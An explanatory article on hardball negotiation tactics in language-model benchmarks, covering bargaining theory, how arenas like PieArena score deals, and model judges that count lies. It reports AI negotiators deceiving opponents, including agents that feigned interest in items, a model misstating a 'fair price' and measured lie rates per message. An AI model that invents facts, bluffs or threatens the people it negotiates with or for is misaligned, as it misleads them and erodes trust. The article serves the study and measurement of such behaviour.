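# Hardball tactics and threats in language-model negotiation benchmarks

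## Bargaining terms and what counts as hardball

A negotiation benchmark is a test in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, bargains with another model or a person. They write to each other in ordinary sentences to haggle over a price, divide a set of items or settle the terms of a contract. Each side knows its own limits but usually not the other's. Researchers then compare the deal with what each side could have got, and some also examine the messages.

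Like stubborn human hagglers, models in these tests often open with extreme figures, concede slowly and invent facts, and they sometimes make threats. A *hardball tactic* is a move that presses for a larger share at the risk of losing the deal or the other side's trust. Judging whether such a move worked requires a few terms from bargaining theory, which a single sale can illustrate.

### A floor of 40 and a ceiling of 60

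Suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle. A shop will give her 40 for it, so she will take nothing less from a private buyer. The buyer knows of an equally good bicycle elsewhere for 60, so he will pay nothing more. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept. Each reservation price depends on the party's *outside option*, which is what they get if they don't reach an agreement. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". When the two sides are bargaining only over price, the outside option directly determines the reservation price. In a job negotiation, though, the outside option might be a rival offer with its own salary, city and start date.

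The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to their outside options, here every price between 40 and 60. Many papers call it the ZOPA, for "zone of possible agreement". The range can be empty. If the shop offered 65 for the bicycle, no price would suit both people, and they would do best not to trade.

Any sale inside the range produces a *surplus* of 20, the total gain over both outside options. At a price of 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5, so her *surplus share* is 15 out of 20, or 75%. At 50, they split the surplus evenly. If the buyer agrees to 65, he commits a *limit violation*, because he is 5 worse off than if he had bought the other bicycle. A negotiation that ends without a sale is an *impasse*, and neither side gets any of the surplus. The *deal rate* is the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

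*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on business-school exercises, extends the same ideas to contracts with many terms. If a deal ω is worth u(ω) to a party whose outside option is worth b, that party's surplus is s(ω) = u(ω) − b. The total surplus is P = s₁ + s₂, and each side's share is its surplus divided by P. With several issues to negotiate, P can grow, because an employer who cares about salary and a candidate who cares about the start date can trade one for the other. In the bicycle sale, P stays at 20, so whatever one side gains the other loses.

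*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), analyzes this second kind of situation. Both people prefer any price in the range to no sale, so each could always concede a little more, and if they know each other's limits, they both know this. The limits alone don't determine whether the price will be 45 or 55. It depends on what each expects the other to accept, so either side can gain by influencing the other's expectations.

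### Five moves in the same haggle

Here are five lines the seller might write while her true floor stays at 40.

| Move | What she writes | What she is trying to change |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme opening offer | "I'm asking 95 for it." | His belief about a fact: how low she can go |
| Bluff | "I won't drop below 55, however long we talk." | His belief about her intentions |
| False claim | "Someone else offered me 57 this morning." | His belief about a fact: her outside option |
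| Ultimatum | "55, or this conversation is over." | The cost of refusing: he loses the sale |
| Threat of further harm | "Pay 55, or I'll tell every seller in town you're a cheat." | The cost of refusing: he loses the sale and his good name |

The opening figure of 95 is an *anchor*, a number meant to pull later offers towards itself. A seller may ask any price she likes, so the anchor is not a lie. But a buyer who can pay only 60 may see 95 and leave.

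People labeling transcripts can easily confuse a bluff with a false claim. Schelling distinguishes deceiving someone about facts, as when a buyer lies about his income, from purely tactical fooling about what one is resolved to do. A researcher who wrote the seller's private instructions can check whether a rival bid of 57 exists, but has no such record of whether the seller was resolved to stay above 55. Schelling describes a buyer who feels quite determined because he is sure that the seller will give in; if the seller does, the buyer can say afterwards that he was not fooling. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling also observes that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds. If a seller announces 55 as her last word and later takes 50, the transcript alone often won't show whether she bluffed or reconsidered.

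In practice, a single message can combine several of these moves. "Someone offered me 57, so it's 55 or I'm leaving" combines a false claim with an ultimatum, and it is also a bluff if the speaker would have stayed. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained over a cheap grocery item. The selling copy set an anchor and misstated a fact in the same message when it called $1.95 a "fair price" in relation to its costs, though its actual floor was $1.29.

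### Threats, warnings and honest limits

Some firm language is not hardball. A seller who says "The shop pays me 40, so I can't go lower" is honestly stating her limit. Saying so even weakens her position, because a buyer who believes her will now offer 41.

A *threat* is a statement that the speaker will make the other side worse off unless it gives way. A *warning* reports what the speaker would do anyway out of self-interest. Schelling calls both "threats" but distinguishes those that only communicate the speaker's incentives from those that announce an act the speaker would have no incentive to carry out when the time came.

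The same sentence can be a warning or a threat. Suppose the seller can get 40 from the shop and writes "then I'll walk away". If the buyer has offered 38, this is a warning, since the shop pays more. If he has offered 50, walking away would cost her 10, so she is threatening to hurt herself in order to hurt him. The buyer doesn't know her floor, so he can't tell which he has received. This is also why an invented rival bid works so well with an ultimatum. If he believes she has a bid of 57, her threat to leave looks to him like a warning.

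When should he believe a real threat? Schelling's answer is that talk is not enough, and that the speaker has to change her own incentives where the other side can see it. His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay $16,000. Let the buyer make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays any more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He no longer has to pretend that $16,000 is his ceiling. He has made it true, and the seller can take it or leave it. (The seller does have a reply. He can seek out the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled.)

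Besides making a bet, a negotiator can stake a reputation that matters in later dealings, or send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the options into reducing one's freedom of action, altering one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. In each case, the penalty for backing down has to exceed the gain from it, as Schelling (1980) works out with small payoff tables in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the bicycle sale, if the seller demands 55 and the buyer holds at 50, the seller gets 10 more by backing down than the shop would pay her. With a penalty of 5 for giving in, she would still do better by selling to the buyer, so her threat to walk out would remain empty. A penalty of 11 would make the threat credible.

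According to that book, a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the speaker more than the target, because its effect depends on whether the target expects it to be carried out. The book adds that a threat usually needs an accompanying promise. The buyer who fears for his reputation has no reason to pay 55 unless he also believes that payment will keep the seller quiet.

Commitment can also prevent a deal. If the buyer binds himself to $16,000 while the seller, not yet knowing this, binds himself to $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. Strangers haggling once by text also have few ways to commit, since they have no reputation to lose and can't show each other a signed bet. On Schelling's account, a careful reader should give most ultimatums in this setting little weight. Only experiments can show whether language models are careful readers in this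 sense.

### Why some worthwhile deals fail

Bargaining can reach an impasse even when nobody makes threats or is stubborn. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know their own valuation of an object but only the rough range of the other's. They proved that if those ranges overlap, so that a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no way of bargaining, including free conversation, can guarantee a sale every time one would benefit both. They assume that both people act in their own interest, that either may refuse to take part and that no outsider subsidises the deal.

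Each side gains by misrepresenting what the item is worth to it. Buyers act as if they value it less than they do, and sellers act as if it cost them more. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* argues that a buyer will report his value honestly only if he receives the entire gain from the trade, and that the same is true of the seller. Getting both to be honest would therefore take twice the gain that the trade produces.

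In the bicycle example, suppose each side's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both people secretly write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher than the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Myerson and Satterthwaite take the best strategies for this game from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson. Rescaled to 100, the seller asks two-thirds of her floor plus 25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of his ceiling plus about 8.3. With a floor of 40 she asks 51.7, and with a ceiling of 60 he bids 48.3, so they don't trade and lose the 20 units of surplus, even though both followed their best strategies.

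Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under these assumptions no other procedure yields a larger total gain on average than this game. Even so, people in this game trade only when the ceiling exceeds the floor by at least 25, so about 44% of the worthwhile deals fall through. Those deals are the small ones, and together they hold only about 16% of the possible gain.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) restates the theorem as applying only when the gains from trade are uncertain. Even then, *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that people who are sufficiently averse to risk can trade efficiently. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by design. Miceli-Barone and colleagues draw the floor for a kilogram of rice from $1.20 to $2.10 and the ceiling from $2.10 to $3.00, so a flat price of $2.10 would suit every pair and any impasse wastes a deal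 worth making. In games where the two ranges overlap, a failed deal may be nobody's fault, so a deal rate below 100% does not by itself show that a model bargained badly.

### From trained hagglers to language-model arenas

Programs learned to play hardball well before ChatGPT. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, collected 5,808 written negotiations between people hired online. In each negotiation, two people had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each was privately told what the items were worth to them, 10 points in total, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

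The researchers trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, so they had it practise against a fixed copy of the original network and reinforced whatever led to high scores. They also had it simulate how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate messages and send the one with the best expected score.

The improved program bargained harder and feigned interest in items it did not want. In one printed dialogue, only the two hats had any value to it. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books, which were worthless to it, in return for the hats. It scored all 10 of its possible points, and the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. They report numerous such cases but give no count, so this work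 does not show how common the trick was. In the printed dialogue, the trick is closer to a bluff than to a false claim, since the program never misstated a fact.

The results of toughness depended on the opponent. Against the imitator, the improved program averaged 8.3 points to 4.2 and closed 94% of its deals. Against people, it averaged 8.0 points per completed deal, compared with the imitator's 6.2, but reached agreement in only 57% of dialogues, compared with 77%. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the two programs scored about the same against people, at 4.6 and 4.7. The people themselves averaged 5.8 points against the imitator but only 4.2 against the improved program. Many of them chose to get nothing rather than yield to a program that kept rephrasing the same demand, and training with a simulated partner had not prepared the program for that.

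With chat models, researchers no longer need to train a negotiator from scratch, because they can describe the role, the limits and the rules in a prompt. The work that Zhu and colleagues list includes a 2023 study in which Fu and colleagues had language models improve at bargaining by playing against each other and reading AI feedback. It also includes two comparisons from 2024, one of four models by Bianchi and colleagues and one of six by Kwon and colleagues. PieArena itself ranks 13 models and, like other recent arenas, scores the lies in the transcripts as well as the deals.

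## How negotiation benchmarks for language models are built and scored

NegotiationArena, an early platform for testing chat models, used nearly the same numbers as the bicycle sale. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had one model sell an object that cost it 40 units of play money to another model that valued it at 60. A single match on the platform includes most of the features that later benchmarks share.

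### One match from start to finish

Each model begins with private instructions. The seller is told its cost, and the buyer is told what the object is worth to it and that it has 100 units to spend. Neither is told the other's cost or valuation. The seller names a price, and the two take turns for up to ten rounds.

On every turn, the model fills in a form where it restates its name, resources and goal, writes down its reasoning, accepts or rejects the last offer, and adds a message and a new proposed trade. The program that runs the match stores everything but hides the reasoning from the other model. The match ends when either side accepts an offer. If the rounds run out first, no trade takes place. If there is a sale, each side's payoff is the difference between the price and its own valuation.

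The form puts offers in a format that a program can read. Restating the goal is also meant to keep the model on task, but it didn't always work. In 20% of its sales games, GPT-3.5 misread its goal as selling for exactly 40, which was its own cost, so the prices alone would have made it look like a soft bargainer.

PieArena matches are less structured. Zhu and colleagues allow up to six rounds of free-form messages, with offers embedded in the text. To close a deal, one side sends a marker followed by the contract terms in a fixed format. The other side either confirms identical terms or replies that it had understood something else. A program then checks the terms against the scenario's rules and calculates the contract's value to each side. If the two sides haven't confirmed a deal by the end, each gets its outside option.

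### The games in the three arenas

NegotiationArena has two other games. In the trading game, one model starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other has the reverse, and each tries to end up with as many units as possible. In the ultimatum game, one model holds $100, and the two must agree on how to divide it or both get nothing. The classic version allows a single proposal, but here the players can make counteroffers for up to eight rounds. Bianchi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, all long since superseded. They ran 60 matches of each game for every ordered pair of models, plus some matches in which GPT-4 played a scripted persona.

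For *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) chose a few settings for each rule and used every combination of them, which gave 1,320 game configurations. Thirteen models released in 2024 and early 2025 played more than 80,000 games across these configurations. In some games the players divide a sum of money, in others they haggle over the price of a product, and in the rest a seller tries to persuade a buyer that a fixed-price product is good.

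In GLEE's price games, the seller and the buyer each have one of four valuations, and the buyer values the product more than the seller does in six of the 16 combinations. Shapira and colleagues count a refusal to trade as the efficient result in the other ten, so a model that closed every deal would score badly. No model played every configuration, so they use a regression to estimate how much each model gains with the rules and the opponent held constant.

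PieArena has fewer games, but they are richer. Its models compete in three business-school cases:

- *Service Quote*: a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job.
- *Hire Talent*: a recruiter and a candidate settle seven terms of a job offer.
- *IP License*: an inventor and a firm agree on an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only if a regulator approves the invention. The firm thinks approval unlikely and the inventor expects it, so a large bonus looks cheap to one and valuable to the other.

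Zhu and colleagues chose the 13 models in PieArena largely through screening tests. They started with 326 models and dropped those they couldn't run reliably, which left 232. Each model then played six matches against a copy of itself in a land sale where no acceptable deal existed. The 149 that walked away every time went on to six matches over a job offer, and 20 passed by reaching a valid deal that beat both sides' outside options in every match. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and impractical models and added newer ones. PieArena's figures on failed and bad deals therefore describe models largely selected for avoiding both, and an arbitrary chatbot may do worse.

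Every match-up also ran in two modes. In base mode, the model gets only its instructions and the conversation. In "pro" mode, two extra steps before each message summarize the other side's position and plan the next move. The planning instructions call for strategic anchoring in the early rounds. A high opening figure in pro mode may therefore result from those instructions, so base mode is better evidence of what models do unprompted.

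### How the rules decide which tactics can appear

A negotiator can only use the tactics that the rules leave room for, and the three arenas differ a good deal here.

| | NegotiationArena | GLEE | PieArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Free text beside a logged offer | Free text in half the configurations | Free text, with offers inside it |
| When an offer binds | When the other side accepts | When the other side accepts | When both sides confirm identical terms |
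| Cost of delay | None before the round limit | Payoffs usually shrink each round when dividing money; no cost in price games | None before the round limit |
| Result of an impasse | Both keep what they have; in the ultimatum game both get nothing | Both get nothing when dividing money; the seller keeps the product in price games | Each side gets its outside option |
| Same partner again | No | Only in some persuasion games | No |

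Without free text, a model can still open high and concede slowly, but it can't invent a rival bid or make a verbal threat. Comparing games with and without messages is therefore a rough test of how much messages affect outcomes. In GLEE's ten-round price games with private valuations, efficiency was 9.2 percentage points above the baseline without messages and 8.3 points above it with them. The margin of error was 1.7 points, so messages made no clear difference. When both sides knew each other's valuations, the figures rose to 16.7 points without messages and 16.3 with them. However, the comparison doesn't separate honest messages from dishonest ones, and it measures whether the right deals happened rather than which side gained more from them.

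Whether offers are binding affects whether a negotiator can use bait and switch. In PieArena, a contractor can offer a low price in round two and withdraw it in round four, because nothing is final until both sides confirm. Zhu and colleagues evidently expected this, since their planning instructions tell the model to resist an opponent who retreats from its best earlier offer.

Delay puts pressure on a player only if waiting reduces what that player receives. When GLEE's players divide money, each has a discount factor δ, and a share p of a sum M agreed in round t is worth M × δ^(t−1) × p. Suppose they split $10,000 evenly in round five. A player with a δ of 0.95 gets about $4,070 in present terms, and one with a δ of 0.8 gets only $2,048. The more patient player can credibly hold out because refusing an offer hurts the other player more. Shapira and colleagues cite a result by the economist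 Ariel Rubinstein for games with known discount factors and no fixed end. Two fully rational players would agree at once, and player A, who makes the first offer, would get a share of (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B), where B is the other player. That share is 83% if A's factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.8, and 53% if both factors are 0.9.

In PieArena, negotiators face no penalty for delay before the sixth round ends. A "final offer" in round two carries little risk for either side, since both know they can keep talking, and pressure to settle builds only near the deadline.

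The rules also determine whether a negotiator can carry out a threat. Some of GLEE's price games last a single round, in which the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. Every offer there is an ultimatum, because the seller can't back down. A PieArena negotiator can hurt the other side only by letting the deal fail, and nothing carries over to the next match, so keeping its word doesn't build a reputation for toughness. It can threaten to ruin the contractor's name or go to court, but it has no move that would do either. On Schelling's account such threats should have no effect, although a model might still concede in response to the wording.

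Reputation matters in GLEE's persuasion games, which last 20 rounds. In some games, the same buyer stays throughout and remembers everything. In others, a new buyer arrives each round and sees only how often earlier buyers bought and how often they got a bad product. A seller who lies in round one can therefore lose sales later. Because the price is fixed, these games can show how models balance honesty against sales but not how they haggle.

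### Playing a copy and playing a rival

Benchmarks also differ in whether a model negotiates with a copy of itself (*mirror-play*) or with a different model (*cross-play*). Zhu and colleagues run 20 mirror-play matches per model over a job offer to measure how much total surplus the two negotiators create. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students reached an average of 87% of the maximum surplus in the same case.

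Mirror-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself, is of little use for testing whether hardball gets a model a better deal. A tough model's gain in one seat is its copy's loss in the other, so its average share over both seats is always half. Mirror-play can show that toughness prevents deals or leaves possible joint gains unrealized, but researchers need cross-play between different models to measure which one takes more from the other.

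The two measures can give quite different results for the same model, because claiming a share of the surplus and enlarging it are separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 in base mode created only 80% of the possible surplus when negotiating with a copy of itself, significantly less than the students did, but it had the highest estimated skill against other models in the multi-issue cases.

In PieArena's cross-play, every model meets every other six times in each role, and each side speaks first in half of those matches. With 13 models, this gives 936 matches per case and mode. This balancing is necessary because a model's role or place in the turn order can affect the result more than which model is playing. In NegotiationArena's trading game, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive matches against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second.

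### From surplus shares to a ranking

Bianchi and colleagues report a win rate and an average payoff. They count a match as won if one side ends up with more than the other, and they leave out ties, including matches in which nothing changed hands. The two measures can rank models differently because the win rate treats a win by one unit the same as a win by ten. In the trading game, GPT-4 won more often than Claude 2.1 when moving second, but its average gain was 1.38 units, compared with 2.45 for Claude.

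PieArena's ranking model works with the size of the win. It gives every model a single skill number θ. When model i takes the first of a case's two roles against model j, its expected surplus share μ is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φ.

The logistic function converts η, which can be any number, into μ, a share between 0 and 1, with η = 0 giving an even split. The term φ is the advantage built into the first role, γ is the effect of speaking first, and x is +1 if model i speaks first and −1 if model j does. Actual shares vary around μ following a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + κ), where κ is larger in cases with more predictable results.

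When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 negotiate the contractor's price in base mode, their fitted skills are 0.460 and −0.444, a difference of 0.904. The first role has an advantage of 0.477, and speaking first is a slight handicap, at −0.158. If GPT-5 has the first role and speaks first, its η is 0.904 − 0.158 + 0.477 = 1.223, and its expected share is 77%. If the models swap roles and GPT-5 still speaks first, Claude's η is −0.904 + 0.158 + 0.477 = −0.269, so Claude's expected share is 43% and GPT-5's is 57%. Swapping roles therefore lowers GPT-5's expected share by 20 points.

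Single matches are still noisy. With the fitted κ of about 15, GPT-5's 77% has a standard deviation of about 10 points. In *Hire Talent*, κ is only about 2.3, and even an evenly matched pairing would have a standard deviation of about 28 points, so one lopsided transcript is weak evidence that a tactic worked.

This approach suits the study of hardball better than counting wins. A win count would miss a tactic that raises a model's share of the surplus from 55% to 65%, because the model wins either way. The fit also doesn't depend on the order in which matches are processed, unlike Elo, the chess rating system, which updates after each match.

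Zhu and colleagues tested how well five methods predict shares in matches not used to fit them. Their full model was off by 13.8 points on average, Elo by 16.9 and a plain win-loss model by 16.5. But most of the improvement seems to come from correcting for role and speaking order. Without those corrections, their model was off by 15.9 points, slightly worse than the 15.6 of a win-loss model with an added step that converts skill gaps into shares. They didn't test a win-loss model with the same corrections, so it's still unclear how much using exact shares helps on its own.

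The ranking can mislead readers about hardball tactics in two ways. First, the researchers define surplus share only for deals that create some surplus, so impasses don't count toward it. A model whose ultimatums ruined one deal in five but won 70% of the surplus in the rest would look very strong, so readers also need to check the deal rate. Second, a single skill score can't show that a tactic works on some opponents but not others. Shapira and colleagues found this kind of dependence on the opponent when models divided money. Mistral Large did poorly overall in the opening role, but it was the best choice in that role against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the other role.

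### Finding anchors and concessions in the offers

Opening offers and concessions are the easiest tactics to measure, because they are numbers. In 100 sales between copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues compared the seller's first price with the final price to see whether higher openings were associated with higher final prices. They also compared each new offer with the midpoint of the previous two offers. If the buyer bids 42 and the seller asks 58, the midpoint is 50. A buyer who then bids 50 is splitting the difference, while one who bids 44 is conceding only 2 units of the 16-unit gap.

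A link between first and final prices doesn't prove that the anchor affected the final price. The researchers varied the seller's cost from match to match, and a seller with a higher cost has reason both to open higher and to hold out for more. To separate the anchor's effect from the cost's, an experimenter would have to set the opening price independently of the cost.

### Finding lies with a model judge

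Lies are in the words, and with thousands of transcripts Zhu and colleagues leave the reading to a *model judge*, a language model that labels what each side wrote. Their judge is GPT-5. It sees the conversation with the models' names removed, along with the private instructions of both sides, and lists each lie with the exact quotation and a reason. It counts three things as lies:

- **Invented facts.** The speaker makes up a person, an approval, a constraint or a new issue and uses it as leverage, such as a boss who has forbidden any further discount.
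- **False statements about the speaker's own position.** These include a wrong figure for its outside option, budget or limit.
- **False statements about the rules.** A recruiter might say that signing bonuses have no cap when the instructions set one.

Opinions, vague remarks such as "budget is tight", wrong arithmetic about the value of a deal and offers that break the rules don't count.

The first category covers more than claims that contradict the speaker's private information, because the judge must treat the instructions as the only facts. If a contractor defends his price by saying that timber has become expensive, and his instructions never mention timber, the judge may well record a lie, even though the scenario has no timber market against which to check the claim. Some of the lies the judge counts are therefore details a model added to fill in a thin story, as a student playing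 the same role might.

Zhu and colleagues also describe the resulting *lie rate* in two ways. Their overview calls it the fraction of a party's messages that contain false claims, but their formula divides the number of lies by the number of messages. If a negotiator sends four messages and tells only two lies, both in the same message, the first definition gives 25% and the second 50%. Most models' rates fall between about 0.1 and 0.4 and are safest to read as lies per message.

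### How far to trust the judge

To choose a judge, Zhu and colleagues had eight models from six companies label all the cross-play matches. The models agreed only modestly on the number of lies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two people then labeled 96 transcripts without seeing any judge's answers, and their lie counts correlated at 0.64. GPT-5's counts had the highest correlation with the average of the two people's counts, at 0.755. Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 were all below 0.25, so a study that used one of them as its judge would have measured something rather different.

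The 0.755 correlation probably overstates GPT-5's agreement with the annotators a little, because the researchers selected GPT-5 using the same 96 transcripts that produced the score. Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's lie counts are accurate. A judge that found exactly twice as many lies as the annotators in every transcript would still correlate perfectly with them. The validation therefore supports comparisons between models reasonably well, but it gives much less support to any claim that a model lies in, say, a third of its messages.

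GPT-5 is also one of the 13 contestants. The researchers checked for favoritism and found that GPT judges were harsher on GPT models, by 0.063 lies per message, while Grok judges were more lenient on Grok models, by 0.078. These differences are noticeable next to lie rates of 0.1 to 0.4, but excluding all judgments of models by their own family moved no model more than two places in the lie-rate ranking.

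### What the judge misses

The judge misses most bluffs because the private instructions don't record what a speaker intends. It can catch "My lowest possible price is 55" but not "I won't drop below 55", so two sellers with the same plan can get different lie rates because of their phrasing. It also doesn't count true statements that mislead the buyer as lies.

Threats have no category. A second judge, GPT-5.2, scores each negotiator from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and the average is the negotiator's reputation. If threats or ultimatums dominate a transcript, the instructions cap the collaboration score at 35. Coercion can also lower the reciprocity and conduct scores. If a negotiator relied on polite ultimatums and lost 15 points on collaboration alone, its reputation would fall by only 3 points. A negotiator that asks few questions and suggests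 no options could lose as much, so readers can't infer the number of threats from the average.

NegotiationArena and GLEE base their main scores on offers and outcomes. A threat therefore affects those scores only if it changes the deal, and even then the scores don't distinguish it from any other successful move. Counting threats requires labeling the transcripts separately, with labels that distinguish an empty threat from an honest warning that another offer is better.

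## Extreme opening offers and slow concessions

A researcher can use the sequence of offers to study how a seller's first price affects the final price, and what the buyer can infer about the lowest price she will accept from her later price cuts.

### How a first price carries through to the deal

In the used bicycle example, the seller's floor is 40 and the buyer's ceiling is 60. Suppose each makes one opening offer and then always proposes the midpoint of the last two offers. If the seller asks 95 and the buyer bids 35, she comes down to 65, he goes up to 50, and their offers converge on 55. If she opens at 65 instead, they converge on 45. Opening 30 higher therefore raises her price by 10 and her share of the surplus from 25% to 75%.

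Under this rule the price settles at one-third of her opening offer plus two-thirds of his. His offer has twice the weight of hers because she makes the first concession. He can therefore counter a high opening with a low one. If he answers 95 with 20, the price drops back to 45, so a high anchor works best on someone who treats it as a reasonable starting point.

Bianchi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 bargained, both sides tended to split the difference. The first and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that a higher opening always came with a higher final price. The sellers' varying costs may account for some of that link.

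An opening price can also sway a more careful buyer, because it is evidence about the seller's floor, the lowest price she will accept. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price game, anyone who knows the seller's strategy (two-thirds of her floor plus 25) and sees an ask of 51.7 can calculate that her floor is 40. The same seller could ask 65 and appear to have a floor of 60. She would often lose the sale by doing this in the sealed game, since she gets only one try. In a ten-round negotiation she can lower her price later, so exaggerating does her little harm unless the buyer leaves.

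### What each concession gives away

Suppose the seller would accept as little as 40 but opens at 95 and then asks for 75, 65 and 60. Her reductions halve each time, from 20 to 10 to 5, so a buyer who extends the pattern will expect her to stop near 55 and may settle just above that. If she had instead come down by 10 each time, to 85, 75 and 65, he would have seen no sign of a limit and would have had good reason to wait.

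Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measure a seller's concession as the part of her remaining room that she gives up:

c = (pₜ − pₜ₊₁) / (pₜ − s),

where pₜ is her current price, pₜ₊₁ her next one and s her floor. If her floor were 55, the first seller would be giving up exactly half of her remaining room each time (20 of 40, then 10 of 20, then 5 of 10). With her real floor of 40, the figures are 36%, 29% and 20%. The buyer sees someone running out of room, while a researcher who knows the floor sees someone slowing down on purpose. The prompt that Bergemann and colleagues give to every model recommends this, in the words "tapered movements to signal limits".

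The signal depends on offers moving in one direction. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a buyer played by GPT-4o-mini proposed a price and then made lower offers. A seller can learn little from such offers about the most the buyer would pay.

### A curve for the whole negotiation

Older work on automated bargaining described the pace of concessions with a single exponent. That can show a buyer who gives way early or one who waits for the deadline, but not one who holds firm, moves quickly in the middle and then holds firm again. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, therefore fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

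y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c).

Here x is the round and y is the offer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The offers are centred on d, b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, and a sets how abruptly the move happens. The offer changes fastest at round c/a.

Suppose the bicycle buyer raises his bid from about 35 to about 55 over six rounds, so that d is 45 and b is 10. With a = 1 and c = 3, his bids are 35.4, 37.4, 45.0, 52.6, 54.6 and 55.0. With a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, his bids rise by nearly as much but more evenly: 37.4, 40.4, 45.0, 49.6, 52.6 and 54.1.

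The *burstiness* measure captures the fastest rate of concession:

τ = |a_scaled| × b_scaled.

Before multiplying, Shah and colleagues rescale a and b separately so that the smallest value of each across their fitted negotiations becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If a ran from 0.2 to 2.2 in the data and b from 0 to 20, the abrupt buyer would have a τ of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the steadier one 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The same bids would get a different τ in another dataset, so readers can't compare τ values across studies.

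The *Concession-Rigidity Index* (CRI) measures how much of the negotiation lies outside the period of rapid movement:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| T),

where T is the number of rounds. The term 1.32/|a| is the distance between the two points where the curve bends most sharply. (The condition printed in the paper would give 1.76, but 1.32 is correct for the sharpest bends.) Over six rounds, the abrupt buyer scores 1 − 1.32/6 = 0.78 and the steadier one 1 − 2.64/6 = 0.56.

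A buyer can have a high CRI without bargaining hard. The formula leaves out b, the size of the concession, so a buyer who jumps from his opening bid to his ceiling would score as very rigid. Shah and colleagues also describe the index in words as the fraction of turns in which someone refuses to concede or repeats an offer. By that definition, both buyers above score 0, because each raises his bid every time.

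### People and four small models sell a house

Shah and colleagues applied these measures to the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They took the human negotiations from an earlier dataset and had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate against a copy of itself 100 times. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars for the version with free-form messages, and the last column gives the seller's share of the surplus, calculated from the deal price.

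| | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Deal price | Seller's share at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.5 | 229.5 | 230.0 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 225.0 | 227.5 | 228.5 | 35% |
| o4-mini | 225.0 | 226.5 | 226.3 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 228.0 | 225.0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 227.0 | 225.0 | 0% |

The "anchor" here is d, the centre of the fitted curve. Shah and colleagues sometimes call it the initial offer, but it can't be, because the human figures would then mean that buyers opened above the sellers' asking prices, leaving nothing to haggle over. The estimates are also rough, since negotiations lasted five or six turns on average, which leaves very few offers for fitting four parameters.

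In this table, only the buyers anchor at the extremes of the bargaining range, although the paper's main conclusion is that models in general do. The sellers' anchors lie between 226.5 and 228, below the middle of the range, so the models look soft as sellers. Removing the messages and leaving only numerical offers barely changed these results.

The GPT-4.1-mini buyer's median purchase was at the seller's floor, the lowest price the seller could accept without taking a loss. Even so, Shah and colleagues interpret the buyer's low scores, a τ of 0.18 and a CRI of 0.008, as a sign that it complied too readily.

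To test whether models adjust to bargaining power, the researchers then rewrote the prompts. A strong seller had keen interest from other buyers and no hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell in a recession "come what may". Buyers were likewise strong, weak or neutral. A negotiator who responds to its own position should get a better price when strong. With a full description of the house in the prompt, the median prices were:

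| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

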